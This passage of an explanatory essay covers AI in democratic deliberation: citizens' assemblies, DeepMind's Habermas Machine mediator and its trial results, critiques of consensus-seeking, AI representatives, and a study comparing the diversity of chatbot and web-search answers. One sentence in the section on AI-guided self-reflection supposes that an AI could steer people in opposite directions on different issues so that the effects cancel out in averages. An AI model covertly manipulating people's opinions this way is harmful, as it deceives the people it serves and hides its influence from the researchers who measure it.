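Advocates of participation want the public to do some of that weighing together. Of the many formats organisers have tried, one is the citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen randomly chosen people usually hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) summarises the research on such assemblies as mixed. Assemblies can bring opinions together or drive them apart, lead to better or worse decisions, and make people more or less likely to take part in politics afterwards.

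People may also feel that they have changed more than they have. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI interviewer and a visual display of other participants' views and experiences. People who used the display said they had learned about the topic and shifted their position slightly, but measurements before and after showed no change in the policies they supported. They did come to understand other people's views better. Whether that counts as failure depends on the aim. The result would disappoint an advocate of the deficit model, but probably not Toomey and Elliott.

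Changing policy is rarer and slower. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay by Tessler and other colleagues, describes how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life, and patients objected that this might be unfair to older people and those in urgent need. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups welcomed it, but the process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues chose this case as a success story, so it shows that participation can change a technical policy, but not how often it does.

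In a smaller exercise, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The exercise will count as full participation only if the county acts on those 35.

### An AI mediator

Assemblies are expensive and small, which is why researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to mediate between people. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A discussion has five steps:

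1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to pick the best.
3. Members rate and rank the leading statements, then privately criticise the winner.
4. The system writes revised statements in response to the criticisms, and members rank those.
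5. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues tested this on 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the AI outperforms professional mediators.

Agreement within groups rose by about 8 points on average. The researchers measured it as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. When one person in a group of five changes sides, the score can change by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to about one such change in every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no rise. But agreement also seemed to rise when a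 human mediator's statement won, which suggests that drafting a shared statement mattered more than the AI.

The system gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Something like this might have helped in Cumbria, where the scientists could overrule the people who raised the objection about fenced sheep.

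However, the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. It could have written a statement about the lambs that farmers and officials both endorsed, even if the statement was wrong about the caesium in the grass. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Even their trial with a representative sample of 200 British residents left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Agreement may be a reasonable aim for questions like seed patents, but it doesn't help a group work out how caesium behaves in peat unless the group also has the evidence.

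Some critics object to making agreement the goal at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites one of them, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion. The paper adds that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, proposes that AI support the relationships between people in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

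People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, particularly those already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea, though, without having seen what such a system produces.

Later projects have used AI at other points in the process. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helped people think through their views before they talked to each other, and their opinions then converged more than those of people who had prepared in other ways. On average, opinions moved in the same direction in every group, which the paper presents as a sign that the AI didn't steer anyone. But an AI could still push people one way on one issue and the opposite way on another, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

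*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because people have little time to read, write and return to a discussion. This would let far more people's views count. But a farmer whose representative attended the meeting would learn nothing from it, and the representative could pass on only what he had thought to tell it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues instead that people should exchange arguments and reach conclusions themselves, with AI supporting them.

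### Does everyone get the same account?

When many people put their questions to a few AI systems, they may all get much the same answers. To measure how varied the answers are, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 language models. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic.

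A simple count of different claims would be misleading, because a model might make one claim constantly and the others almost never. The researchers therefore used a measure that ecologists apply to species, called Hill-Shannon diversity. If pᵢ is the share of all the claims that belong to group i, then:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four claims each make up a quarter of the total, the diversity is 4. If one makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the diversity is about 1.8, which means the answers are slightly less varied than if two claims were equally common.

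Web search scored 3,110 on average, and the most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search. Some reports in September 2026, including ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), misreported this as chatbots being 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers had too few web pages to capture everything a search could find.

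Answers from every model family except Qwen have become more varied since late 2022, which counts against the fear that AI is steadily narrowing what people can know. Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. Giving a model web pages to draw on increased average diversity the most, by about 70% compared with answers from memory, but the benefit was greater for American topics than for many others. For five of the eight countries tested, answers on country-specific topics matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one.

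These results provide little direct evidence about science, because most of the topics were historical events, public figures and general subjects such as democracy or K-pop. GPT-5 is also no longer a current model. The measure does not account for accuracy, so a false claim adds as much variety as a true one. It also reflects what a large number of people would see between them. An individual who reads only the first search result may come across fewer claims than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

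For many scientific questions, nothing is lost when everyone gets the same answer. Everyone who asks whether antibiotics cure flu should be told that they don't. But something is lost on the questions in the right-hand column of the table on modified food, where people who hear only one way of weighing the drawbacks may not realise there are others. Giving everyone the same answer is also dangerous when the experts are wrong. If every farmer, official and journalist in 1986 had consulted the same explainer, they would all have read about clay, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. An explainer that searched local sources and asked farmers about their land would have been more likely to find out about the peat.
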